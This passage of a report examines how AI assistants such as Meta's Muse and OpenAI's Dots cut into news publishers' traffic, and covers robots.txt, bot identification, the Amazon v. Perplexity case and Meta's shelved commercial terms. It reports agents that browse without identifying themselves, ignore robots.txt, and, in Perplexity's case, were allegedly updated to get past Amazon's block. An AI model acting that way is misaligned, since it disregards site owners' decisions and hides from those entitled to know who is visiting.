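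Some publishers have lost much more than the average. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites the music site Stereogum, which blamed the summaries for a 70 per cent loss of advertising revenue. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 per cent between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21 per cent of its staff. That comparison starts before ChatGPT existed and two years before AI Overviews, so AI may not explain all of the fall.

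### When the assistant also makes the sale

Review sites can lose more from each missed visit than newspapers do. If a site earns 4 per cent commission on a £300 vacuum cleaner (another invented figure), one lost sale costs it £12, as much as the newspaper in the example earns from 300 visits.

In Pachal's robot vacuum test in October 2026, Muse relied most on Vacuum Wars. Another of its sources did little more than repackage Vacuum Wars' data, so the same testing may have influenced the answer twice. Muse then directed Pachal to Best Buy, Target and manufacturers' own shops. Vacuum Wars earns its money from links to shops, nearly all of them to Amazon, which blocks Muse. Even if Meta wanted to preserve the reviewer's commission, it currently could not through Amazon.

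It is less clear whether Meta collected the money instead. Pachal checked several links and found nothing that would identify Muse as the source of the sale, although one carried the manufacturer's own Facebook advertising code. He could not tell whether Meta already takes a fee on purchases made inside the app.

A single test can show that Muse is able to use a reviewer's work and send the buyer to a shop that doesn't pay the reviewer, but not how often this happens. Pachal acknowledges this, describing his experiment as "one test, in one app". The experiment also doesn't show that Vacuum Wars lost a sale, because without Muse, Pachal might never have visited the site, or might have read the review and bought nothing. A better test would cover many products and users and include a group who shopped without an assistant.

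### How many people get news from AI

The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10 per cent of people across the countries in its annual survey use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent in 2025. Only 1 per cent call it their main source. Weekly use is 17 per cent in the youngest age group and 5 per cent in the oldest.

The use of AI for news has grown most in parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. In the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026), Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the survey report, says that use in the United States has been much more stagnant. The UK has the lowest figure of any country, at 4 per cent. Muse and Dots have therefore launched in two countries where few people were using AI for news, which limits the damage they can do to publishers in the short term.

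The survey also found that, in 27 countries, 4 per cent of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The 4 per cent is a share of all respondents, including people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9 per cent use them for news, so a little under half of those users say they click through regularly. That is much better for publishers, but people may overstate how often they click through, and ChatGPT's tiny share of page views suggests that many do.

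People who use chatbots for news tend to be those most interested in it. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18 per cent use chatbots for news, compared with 7 per cent of those who get news once a day. Publishers presumably most want to keep the heavy users, because keen readers are more likely to subscribe. If these readers switch to briefings first, the visits publishers lose could be worth more than average.

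Ross Arguedas attributes the link between using chatbots for news and being interested in news partly to effort, because people have to open a chatbot and type a question. A scheduled briefing removes most of that effort, so some of its readers may be people who rarely visited news sites. Publishers would lose few visits from those readers.

### What executives expect

The Reuters Institute surveyed 280 news leaders in 51 countries and territories, who forecast that traffic from search engines would fall by 43 per cent over three years. About a fifth expected to lose more than 75 per cent of it, while a few expected to lose less than 20 per cent.

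The 43 per cent figure is a forecast, unlike the fall of about a third that Chartbeat measured. The institute chose its respondents for their positions rather than sampling publishers at random. Still, many respondents can see their own company's traffic, so the forecast is more than a guess.

In the same survey, three-quarters of executives said they expect AI agents to have a large or very large effect. They answered before Muse and Dots existed, so this is better evidence of how seriously the industry takes agents than of what Muse will do. Because of these fears, many publishers already plan to produce more original reporting and less general news, which they expect chatbots to supply.

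### Could the loss be smaller than it looks?

Some publishers have kept most of their traffic. In the study of early chatbot users, visits to the 500 largest websites did not decline significantly, while traffic to the many small sites, which together made up a quarter of the total, fell 41.8 per cent. Even the 6 per cent fall in Chartbeat's total may have little to do with AI, because elections made 2024 an unusually busy year for news.

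Visitors who arrive from AI tools may also be worth more than average. Someone who has read a summary of the hospital story and still taps the link probably wants the whole article. Google claims that its AI Overviews send websites higher-quality visits, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed or how quickly they left. Their study did not cover visitors from ChatGPT. In the illustrative sum, each of the 1,000 people who tapped a link would have to earn the newspaper £1, 25 times the normal amount, to make up for the displaced visits.

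Chartbeat found that the average news article gets 4.8 page views from AI platforms, compared with 10.6 for an article about homes and gardens. These figures show how thinly the visits are spread over a large number of news articles. They don't measure how long anybody stayed, so they don't establish Chartbeat's claim that people who reach news sites from AI tools "get their answer and leave".

AI answers are not the only reason for the decline. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that search traffic to news publishers held steady until May 2024, a year and a half after ChatGPT came out. It fell after Google introduced AI Overviews that month, but Google also changed its ranking system in August, so the two effects are hard to separate. They also found that publishers who blocked AI crawlers had about 7 per cent fewer visits in the following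 weeks. If blocking caused that loss, appearing in AI answers was bringing publishers some readers.

Publishers have also lost traffic from social media, with referrals from Facebook falling by 43 per cent and those from X by 46 per cent over roughly three years. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google has given more space to posts from X and YouTube in Discover, its feed of suggested articles for phones. Discover supplied 14.9 per cent of page views in early 2026, more than twice as much as Google Search, so a change there can reduce a publisher's traffic more than an AI Overview does. Google has since begun adding AI summaries to Discover as well.

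These objections are good reasons not to blame AI for every lost visit, but they don't invalidate the experiment, which changed only the summary. Assistants may also threaten the traffic that has held up despite search summaries. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that direct visits and internal traffic have partly made up for the search losses, and that email and apps supply a growing share of visits. A reader who opens a newspaper's app every morning doesn't need Google, but an assistant's 7:30 briefing could replace the habit of opening the app or the newspaper's email.

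### Why there are no figures for Muse or Dots

None of these studies isolates the effect of Muse or Dots. The experiment ended in February 2026, and Chartbeat's figures cover the period before either assistant launched. The Media Leader gives numbers of daily Muse users, but estimating lost visits would also require knowing how many of those people read news in the app and what they would have read otherwise.

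Newer traffic data might not show how many readers publishers lose to assistants. When someone taps a link in an email, an app or a private message, the publisher's software often can't tell where the visit came from. Chartbeat calls this "dark social", and its share of traffic rose from about 7 per cent in 2024 to 10 per cent in January 2026. A tap on a link that Muse sends in WhatsApp could easily be counted the same way, so publishers may undercount the readers whom assistants send them, and they have no way to count those who never visit.

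Researchers could adapt the browser experiment to measure those missing visits. They would recruit people who already use Muse or Dots, set up a daily news briefing for a random half, and record how often each group opened news sites and apps. The experiment would need to run for at least six months because of the delay among early chatbot users.

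## Can publishers see or block an assistant's visits?

A newspaper can usually recognise an assistant that opens one of its pages and identifies itself accurately. The newspaper can't detect an assistant that writes a briefing from a stored index or from somebody's email. Newspapers can block assistants, but the simplest method, a robots.txt file, is least effective against visits made for a particular user. Meta and OpenAI both reserve the right to ignore the file for those visits.

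### What a visit leaves behind

A web server is the computer that sends out a site's pages, and it normally keeps a log of every request. An entry for the hospital story, shortened and with an invented address, might look like this:

```
203.0.113.25   07:30:04   /news/hospital-to-close   ChatGPT-User/1.0
```

The number at the start is the internet address that the request came from. The time, the page requested and the user agent follow. The user agent is the name the visiting software gives itself, such as Chrome or Safari for an ordinary browser. This name proves little because the visitor chooses it. An address is much harder to fake, and OpenAI publishes the addresses its bots use, so a newspaper can check whether a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User really came from OpenAI.

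Newsrooms get most of their audience figures from analytics scripts, not from the log. These small programs run in the reader's browser and report how the reader arrived, how long they stayed and whether they had visited before. A simple bot copies the text without running the script, so it appears in the log but not in the audience figures. Muse and Dots have full browsers, which may well run the script, so the newspaper could count the assistant as a person.

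### What the newspaper sees on each route

If the assistant opens the hospital story for a user, the log records the visit at about the time of the briefing, but it doesn't identify the user.

An assistant that works from a search index leaves even less evidence in a publisher's log. The log may show a crawler's visit from the night before, but not whether the text from that visit ended up in one briefing or ten thousand. If the AI company uses another company's index, the crawler in the log won't have the AI company's name.

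When an assistant uses a subscriber's login, the newspaper knows whose account it is but may not realise that the subscriber isn't the one reading. If a dot signed in every morning, the subscriber would look unusually loyal, even if they were about to cancel.

Publishers can make the opposite mistake with newsletters. They often count opens by putting a tiny image in each email, which loads from a server when the message appears on screen. An assistant that reads the text through an email connector probably doesn't load the image. A subscriber who gets a summary of the newsletter from an assistant every morning would then appear never to open it, and a publisher that regularly removes inactive addresses might remove that person from the list.

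Under a licensing deal, the publisher supplies the articles itself, so it knows what it has sent. Whether it learns how people used them depends on the contract.

### The bots that Meta and OpenAI declare

Meta and OpenAI each publish a list of their bots for website owners. Training crawlers collect text for building models, and search crawlers collect pages so that the companies' products can find and cite them. Both lists also include a bot that fetches pages in response to users' requests.

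| Purpose | Meta's bot | OpenAI's bot | Does it obey robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Meta-ExternalAgent | GPTBot | Yes, according to both companies |
| Search | Meta-WebIndexer | OAI-SearchBot | Yes, according to both companies |
| User-triggered fetch | Meta-ExternalFetcher | ChatGPT-User | Not necessarily: both companies allow for exceptions |

OpenAI treats the settings for training and search as independent, so a newspaper can appear in ChatGPT's search answers and still refuse to have its work used for training. Meta's crawler Meta-ExternalAgent gathers text both for training and for "improving products by indexing content directly", so a publisher can't refuse one use without refusing the other.

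The companies all say they exempt user-triggered fetches because a person asked for the page. This is the browser argument again, and it is reasonable when a user asks about one article. But Meta says it also uses Meta-ExternalFetcher to evaluate and improve its agents' abilities, which sounds more like product development than fetching a page for a user.

OpenAI's exemption is fairly new. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI's documentation applied robots.txt to ChatGPT-User as well until 9 December 2025. The change has practical effects, since ChatGPT-User opened forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in their robots.txt files, according to Search Engine Journal.

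AI companies can choose whether to obey robots.txt when they fetch pages for users. Search Engine Journal also reports that Anthropic promises to obey the file with all three of its bots, including Claude-User, which makes such visits, while Perplexity generally ignores it for them. Only 9 per cent of European sites use robots.txt to block Claude-User, although it is the only bot of this kind whose owner has promised to obey the file.

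It isn't clear which bot names Muse and Dots use when they visit websites. OpenAI's bot list as of July 2026 and Meta's as of August both predate the assistants' launch. Meta-ExternalFetcher seems to fit Muse, because Meta says it helps AI navigate websites to complete tasks, but Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. ChatGPT-User is only a guess for Dots, because Better Robots' technical guide *ChatGPT-User vs GPTBot vs OAI-SearchBot* treats ChatGPT agent, the forerunner of Dots, as separate from that bot.

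A newspaper could check at little cost how an assistant identifies itself. It could publish a test page that nothing links to, ask Muse or a dot to open it, and look in the server log for the visitor's name and IP address. It would have to repeat the test now and then because the companies can change either detail.

### What robots.txt can and cannot do

A publisher puts robots.txt at the top level of its site, where any bot can read it before requesting other pages. A newspaper that wanted to appear in AI search but not in training data might use this:

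```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: meta-externalagent
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: meta-webindexer
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: ChatGPT-User
User-agent: meta-externalfetcher
Disallow: /
```

A single slash stands for the whole site, so the first group keeps the training crawlers out. The second group lets the search crawlers read everything except the subscribers' folder. The last group asks the user-triggered bots to stay away, a request that Meta and OpenAI may ignore. Changes can take about a day to take effect.

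Robots.txt doesn't affect pages that a crawler copied last year, a newsletter in a user's inbox, or another site that repeats the story. It also can't stop a bot whose operator ignores it. *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, specification.website's guide for web developers, warns that the file is "not a security boundary" and that each subdomain needs its own. A newspaper that runs its sports pages on a separate subdomain could easily forget to add one there.

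Publishers can also lose readers by blocking too much. According to the same guide, a rule against all bots also shuts out Google, which still sends publishers far more readers than ChatGPT. In a September 2026 sample of about 668,000 websites, only 13 per cent had set any rules for AI, according to specification.website, though the sample covers all kinds of site and news publishers have more reason than most to set them.

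A publisher that blocks the search crawlers loses citations. OpenAI says that sites that block OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, although ChatGPT may still show a plain link to them. Meta says that allowing Meta-WebIndexer helps it cite and link to a site in Meta AI's responses.

Refusing only the user-triggered bots shouldn't remove a publisher from search, because OpenAI doesn't use ChatGPT-User to decide what may appear there, but it could make the summaries worse. An assistant that can't open the hospital story may have to rely on a search extract, which might not mention that only one ward is closing. If the summary then got the story wrong, the newspaper would still be cited as the source.

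### Refusing visitors at the network level

A publisher that doesn't want to rely on compliance can have its server refuse the request. Botcrawl's *ChatGPT-User*, a page in a directory of bots, gives a one-line rule that returns an error to any visitor using that name. Larger publishers usually pay a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai to examine each request and block unwanted bots before they reach the site. OpenAI advises advertisers whose pages it can't reach to check whether such a service is blocking its crawlers.

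A blocking service is much stronger than robots.txt because the visitor doesn't have to cooperate. But it works best on bots that identify themselves accurately, so it tends to penalise the more honest AI companies. To catch other bots, it has to use each visitor's IP address and behaviour to distinguish bots from people. Rules that are too strict will also block some readers, perhaps including people who use privacy software or accessibility tools. A national newspaper can employ someone to watch for these errors, but a local weekly will probably use its web host's default settings.

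The publisher must also decide which visitors to block. Blocking all of OpenAI's addresses would shut out its search crawler along with its training crawler, causing the same loss of citations as before.

### Logins and paywalls

A login protects an article much better than asking crawlers to stay away, as long as the server withholds the text until the reader signs in. A crawler without an account then gets only the headline and perhaps the opening paragraph.

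This doesn't keep out an assistant that signs in with a subscriber's account. In that case, the newspaper has at least sold a subscription, and it could add rules about assistants to its subscription terms. It could also limit how many articles an account can open in an hour, which would slow bulk copying but do little about a five-story briefing.

The main drawback of a registration wall is that it turns away readers as well as assistants. Most people who follow a link to a local story won't register to read it, so the publisher loses advertising income and casual visitors who might later subscribe. The wall also makes the assistant more likely to use a free source, such as the hospital's own announcement.

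### Signatures that prove who is visiting

A cryptographic signature lets a website check that a request comes from the AI company it names. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public one. Its software uses the secret key to sign details of each request, such as the website's name and the time, and the website checks the signature with the public key. Only someone with the secret key could have produced the signature, and because it covers the time, a copy soon stops working.

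ChatGPT agent signed its requests this way, so OpenAI has shown it can be done. But neither Meta's nor OpenAI's list of bots mentions signatures, and it is unclear whether Muse or Dots uses them. If they did, a newspaper could confidently let in a dot working for a subscriber and refuse an impostor.

A signature identifies the company behind a visit, but it doesn't oblige that company to name the newspaper or pay it. Signatures also don't help with visitors that don't sign, and a newspaper can't refuse them all because human readers don't sign their requests. The publisher also needs signature-checking software, which network companies can supply.

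### Charging for each visit

A website can charge a bot for access instead of refusing it. In July 2025, Cloudflare began testing a system that answers a bot's request with the publisher's price and a long-standing web error code, 402, which means "Payment Required". If the bot's operator agrees to the price, the bot can repeat the request and receive the page. Publishers can also use the Really Simple Licensing standard to state what AI companies may train on, summarise or cite, and what they owe in return, according to CJR.

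The right price depends on how often the assistant visits. In the earlier invented example, a newspaper's stories appeared in 100,000 briefings in a month, which cost it £1,200 in lost visits from readers and brought in £40 from people who tapped a link. Without a licence fee, it would need another £1,160 to break even. If the assistants opened an article again for every briefing, the newspaper could make that up by charging 1.16p a visit. If the AI company fetched each of 50 stories once and reused the text, the newspaper would have to charge £23.20 a visit. A publisher can't work out the right price per visit without knowing which of these happens, unless its terms also charge for reuse.

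The AI company can also decline to pay, and probably would for any story it can get elsewhere for free. A small paper may not earn enough from these charges to justify setting up the system. The charges are most useful if many publishers adopt them together and block bots that don't pay, since an AI company has no reason to pay for a page its bot can read for free.

### Amazon's block on Muse

The clearest example of a site refusing Muse is the online shop Amazon, which began blocking it on 20 September 2026, twelve days after Muse launched. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from the assistant. Meta declined, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, and people who sent Muse to Amazon started getting a message that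 an unauthorised agent had broken the store's conditions of use.

Amazon's spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, compared Muse to a food delivery app, which she said should operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon also said that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that the agent didn't identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had earlier promised that Muse can't see passwords, but that doesn't address the complaint about identification. Constantin reports that Meta didn't respond to three news organisations that asked about the block.

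Amazon objects that agents bypass the pages it tailors to each customer, much as an assistant's briefing bypasses a newspaper's front page and subscription offers. Amazon also has a commercial interest in bringing people to its own pages.

Amazon's block of Meta's shopping agent shows that a site can stop an assistant even if, as Amazon says, the assistant doesn't identify itself. But Amazon has a large security staff, and its shoppers have to log in to buy anything, so it knows far more about them than a newspaper knows about someone reading a free article. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

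### Is the user's permission enough?

Amazon is also suing Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. The case raises the question of whether an agent may enter a site because its user has an account there, even when the site's owner has forbidden it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's allegation that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that, within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version of Comet to get past it.

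Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law, and at first it won. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of unauthorised access and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon while the case continued. She followed an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, a start-up that had entered Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. Meta, which owns Facebook, was on the website's side in that case, but for Muse it needs an argument closer to the one Power Ventures made.

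The appeals court put the order on hold and then, on 4 August, cancelled it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents. The ruling's central point, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), was that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

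McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the hacking law applies to people and companies, and that the judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". By this reasoning, if the user is the one who enters the site, Perplexity hasn't entered it. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary people into criminals for using an agent.

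Amazon lost its injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping agent, but the ruling covered only two statutes at an early stage of one case. The judges explicitly left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, and said Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. The ruling also does not require any site to let an agent in, so a newspaper can still use the technical blocks described above. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that publishers now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar.

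Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports, but the court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a revised complaint in the lower court that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. There seems to be no ruling on it yet. For now, a user's permission probably protects an agent's maker from this particular hacking claim in the western states the court covers, but it may not excuse a breach of contract.

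A contract claim would suit newspapers less than it suits Amazon. Subscribers agree to terms that could forbid assistants, but someone who reads a free article may have agreed to nothing. A newspaper would also be reluctant to accuse its own subscribers of breaking the rules. Eric Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog McCarthy was writing on, worries that if more sites set up barriers by contract, people could get into legal trouble for not checking whether they had permission to visit.

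An Amazon victory could also hurt journalists, who sometimes use automated tools to collect information from websites whose owners don't want them to. The Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), which describes a brief that the free-speech organisation filed jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union, warns that Amazon's reading of the hacking laws would discourage such reporting. A rule that kept Muse off a newspaper's site could also stop the paper's reporters from using these tools on the site of a landlord or betting company.

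### The British bill on disguised bots

British publishers are asking more narrowly for a law that would make bots identify themselves. The Automated Online Software (Access and Transparency) Bill would require any bot that visits a UK website to declare who operates it, how to contact the operator and why it is accessing the content. Damian Hinds, a Conservative MP, introduced it in June 2026 after working on it with the News Media Association.

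In October, leaders of eight national newspapers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to ask for his support. Tobitt lists the chief executives of the Guardian's parent company, the Financial Times and the Daily Mail, the publishers of the Times and the Sun, and the editors of the Telegraph, the Express and the Daily Record. The leaders argued that unidentifiable bots were already taking valuable content and imposing costs on businesses, while the debate about AI focused on distant dangers.

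The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 16 October, the day Tobitt's report appeared. It is unclear whether it passed that stage. Hinds introduced it as a private member's bill, not a government one, and few such bills become law without government help. Burnham could back this bill or introduce a similar one of his own.

If the law passed, it would fix the weakest part of a publisher's defences, because robots.txt and most network blocks work better when bots give their real names. It would not require an AI company to pay or to leave when asked. The publisher would still have to block the bot, and regulators would have to find and punish operators that lied, some of them abroad.

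The law's wording will matter a great deal for Muse and Dots. Tobitt gives search indexing and AI training as examples of the purposes a bot might declare, and a briefing for one user is neither. The law would also need to define who "operates" an assistant. Most people would probably say Meta or OpenAI, but the American judges decided that the user had entered Amazon's store. If a British court reasoned the same way, a careless definition could put the duty to declare on the user.

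## What did Meta's new terms ask of publishers, and what did regulators do?

In October 2026, Meta drafted terms that would have required all businesses on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp to let it copy their websites. A newspaper would have had to agree by contract to copying that its robots.txt file might forbid. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, drew attention to the terms on 15 October. Meta narrowed them the next day and shelved them indefinitely on 5 November.

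### What the clause said

Meta's commercial terms are its contract with anyone who uses its services for business. Kubicki (2026) explains in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* that a business doesn't have to buy advertisements for the terms to apply. Running a Facebook Page, an Instagram account or a WhatsApp channel is enough, so the terms would have applied to a newspaper that only posts its headlines on Facebook.

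The main clause, reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), authorised Meta to use automated software to "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" web pages "associated with your products or services", and to return periodically for updates. It also covered pages that the business or other users made available through Meta's services. The News/Media Alliance's *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), written for more than 2,000 American publishers, says this covers every article on a publisher's website. That seems right, since a newspaper's articles are its products.

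Under the first draft of the terms, Meta could also use the material to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reports that on 16 October Meta removed "train" and limited the uses to "advertising and business products".

Three legal experts who reviewed the first draft for Nieman Lab thought it "could be used to argue" that Meta may scrape news sites (copy their text with software) and train AI on the results (Heer, 2026, *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*). But the draft did not mention AI, and their reading relied heavily on the single word "train".

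Removing the word did not satisfy them. Legal experts warned that the new version still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt, according to a Nieman Lab follow-up quoted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026). "Develop" and "improve" could also include training, since training a model on news articles to write better advertisements arguably improves an advertising product.

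The clause also let Meta "create test credentials". Pachal reports that James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said this would allow Meta to sign up as a fake user and get past registration walls. The News/Media Alliance complained that Meta had not said whether it would do the same at paywalls. Such accounts would weaken one of a newspaper's better defences against crawlers.

### What Meta says the clause was for

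Andy Stone, Meta's vice-president of communications, wrote on 16 October that Meta wanted "accurate information about products for sale on third-party websites" for its advertisements and recommendations, and that the update was "not about scraping news sites" (quoted in Buchanan, 2026, *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*). Pachal thinks the real reason was probably mundane. Meta says the wording came from its terms for AI-generated advertisements, which it was merging into the main contract. Software that designs an advertisement for a shoe shop does need to read the shop's website.

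The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for how broad the clause is. Meta could have limited the clause to pages about products for sale, or exempted news publishers, and still collected every product's price.

Meta also said that it wasn't changing how it crawls websites and that publishers could keep using robots.txt, according to Guaglione's *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (2026). Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026) reports that a spokesperson told Nieman Lab that Meta had no plans to use the terms as a legal basis for ignoring the file. Publishers could believe both statements and still object, because the terms would have changed what Meta was allowed to do, whatever it did at first, and Meta could change its plans more easily than a publisher could renegotiate a contract.

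Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that by asking for permission Meta was "implicitly acknowledging that permission is required". Her argument is not strong. Companies often ask for permission they don't think they need, because asking is cheaper than a lawsuit. Heer suspects Meta did this, since American courts have disagreed about whether AI developers may use copyrighted work without a licence.

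### Why refusing would be costly

The draft had no opt-out. A business that kept using its account would have accepted the terms, and one that objected would have had to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". Nieman Lab noted that virtually every news organisation has at least one Meta business account.

Leaving Facebook and Instagram costs publishers less than it once did, because Facebook now sends them far fewer readers, but it can still cost more than staying. The invented newspaper in the earlier example lost £960 a month to AI briefings. If Facebook and Instagram sent it 30,000 visits a month, worth 4p each, leaving would cost it £1,200 a month. It could also no longer advertise subscriptions there, and Muse could still summarise a rival's report on the hospital.

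Brooker reports that two small papers, Fjell-Ljom in the Norwegian town of Røros and McKinley Park News in the United States, left anyway. Losing them will hardly affect Meta. It has blocked news on its platforms in Canada since 2023, which suggests that it needs publishers less than they need it.

Even with a proper opt-out, publishers might still feel pressure to accept the terms. The Norwegian Media Businesses' Association wants Meta to promise that it won't marginalise publishers who refuse, presumably because Meta could show their posts to fewer people. Meta has also begun charging some accounts to post links, through a subscription called Meta One. Pachal points out that a publisher could pay to link to an article that Meta's bots could copy for free.

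### What the clause could mean for Muse

The first draft covered "Meta Company Products", which the News/Media Alliance says included Muse. If so, Meta could have claimed permission to use a newspaper's articles in Muse's briefings as well as for training. It is less clear whether Muse falls under the revised draft, which refers to advertising or business products. Most people wouldn't call a consumer assistant like Muse either of those, but Meta expects to earn commissions from retailers through it, and the Alliance complains that the draft left the phrase undefined. Two weeks after the revision, the CMA, the UK's competition regulator, still thought the terms could let Meta use publishers' content for its AI features.

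The permission would probably matter most for a search index, since the clause allowed Meta to index and store pages and revisit them for updates. It would matter less when Muse opens an article for one user, because Meta already exempts those visits from robots.txt.

Accepting the clause could also weaken a newspaper's position in court. Amazon now relies on contract law in its case against Perplexity. A newspaper that sued Meta on the same grounds would have to explain why it had signed a contract allowing Meta to crawl its site.

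### From the first report to the pause

The News/Media Alliance (2026), the American trade body, reacted first, calling the terms "outrageous and probably illegal" on 16 October. On 22 October, publishers' organisations around the world sent letters of protest, and the Alliance asked Mark Zuckerberg to withdraw the terms before they were due to take effect on 30 October.

The next day, Meta moved the date to 20 November, saying it needed more time to explain the changes. Digiday called this a month's extension, but it was three weeks. Meta was under pressure from regulators as well as publishers. *Meta delays business terms update over data scraping concerns* (Hutchinson, 2026), citing Reuters, linked the delay to regulators in the EU and the UK who wanted clarity.

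On 28 October, a Norwegian court temporarily suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies. Stone promised the same day that Meta would consult the industry fully, and said it would delay the terms again if the consultation ran past 20 November. Two American senators, the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Marsha Blackburn, also asked Zuckerberg to withdraw the terms. The CMA opened an investigation on 30 October, and within days a Brazilian court issued an injunction too.

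The News Media Association, the British trade body, still wasn't satisfied, and its chief executive, Theo Bamber, called the delay "not a solution". On 4 November, Bamber told Press Gazette that publishers were "shocked and disgusted" and that Meta was holding them "over a barrel" by demanding their content to train its AI. Meta had removed the word "train" by then, so the complaint fits the first draft better than the second, but the experts' doubts about the revision make it hard to call Bamber wrong. Publishers also still officially had until 20 November to accept the terms or leave.

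The next day, 5 November, Meta took down the preview of the terms and announced that they "will not take effect on November 20, 2026". Its existing terms remain in force, and the company seems not to have set a new date.

A newspaper with a Facebook Page has therefore not given Meta the broad permission in the drafts. According to Kubicki, the current commercial terms date from March 2024 and have no crawling clause. But Meta's advertising terms of August 2025 do let it crawl advertisers' websites, so a newspaper that advertises subscriptions on Facebook has probably already agreed to some crawling.

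### What the CMA can do about Meta

British competition law gives the CMA two ways to deal with a powerful technology company. It can investigate suspected abuse under the Competition Act 1998, or it can use a newer regime for digital markets, which took effect in January 2025. That regime gives it strong powers only over companies it has designated as having "strategic market status".

| | Competition Act 1998 | Digital markets regime |
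|---|---|---|
| What the CMA has to establish | The company dominates a market and has abused that position | The company has substantial, entrenched market power and strategic significance in a digital activity |
| What the CMA can then do | Fine the company | Set rules for how the company must behave |
| Case affecting publishers | Meta's commercial terms, open since 30 October 2026 | Google Search, with rules on AI since June 2026 |

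Meta does not have strategic market status. When the CMA (2026) announced the investigation, it said its powers under the digital regime are limited for companies without that status, so it chose the older law to act urgently. The CMA can also order temporary measures to prevent significant damage while a case continues. *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms to use publishers' content* (Rijo, 2026) reports that fines could reach 10 per cent of a company's turnover.

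Shelving the terms doesn't end the case, which covers the existing terms as well as the revisions, according to the CMA's *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026). The CMA expects to spend until January 2027 gathering its first evidence. It may then close the case or send Meta formal objections, to which Meta can reply before a final decision. Meta said it welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach", according to *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI* (Stanciuc, 2026).

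The hardest part may be showing that Meta dominates a relevant market. Meta will presumably point out that publishers can also find readers through Google, email and their own apps. The Norwegian association says the court there agreed that Meta is dominant, but that was a preliminary decision under another country's law.

Bamber wants the government to back the CMA in using its digital markets powers against Meta, but the CMA's board won't consider the next proposals for designation until spring 2027. Google's case took about 17 months, from the start of the investigation in January 2025 to the first rules in June 2026. At the same pace, rules for Meta would arrive in the second half of 2028, when many people may already be used to morning briefings.

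### What the CMA has required of Google

The CMA designated Google in October 2025 for general search and search advertising. On 3 June 2026, it decided that publishers must be able to opt out of Google's AI Overviews and stop Google from using their work to train its models, according to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*. When an AI answer uses a publisher's work, Google must name the publisher clearly and include a prominent link. It must also give publishers data on how people engage with their material in its AI features.

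These rules address two of Press Gazette's complaints about Muse and Dots. The opt-out gives publishers some control, and the data would let them see part of what happens after Google uses an article. Steptoe's *The tiger awakes* adds that companies harmed by a breach can enforce the rules, which they couldn't do with a voluntary commitment. Meta's assurance that it has no plans to override robots.txt is much weaker than these rules.

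The Council's summary lists no duty to pay publishers. In *Digital Markets*, the News Media Association, a British trade body, urges the regulator to bring in payment quickly and to designate Meta's Facebook next.

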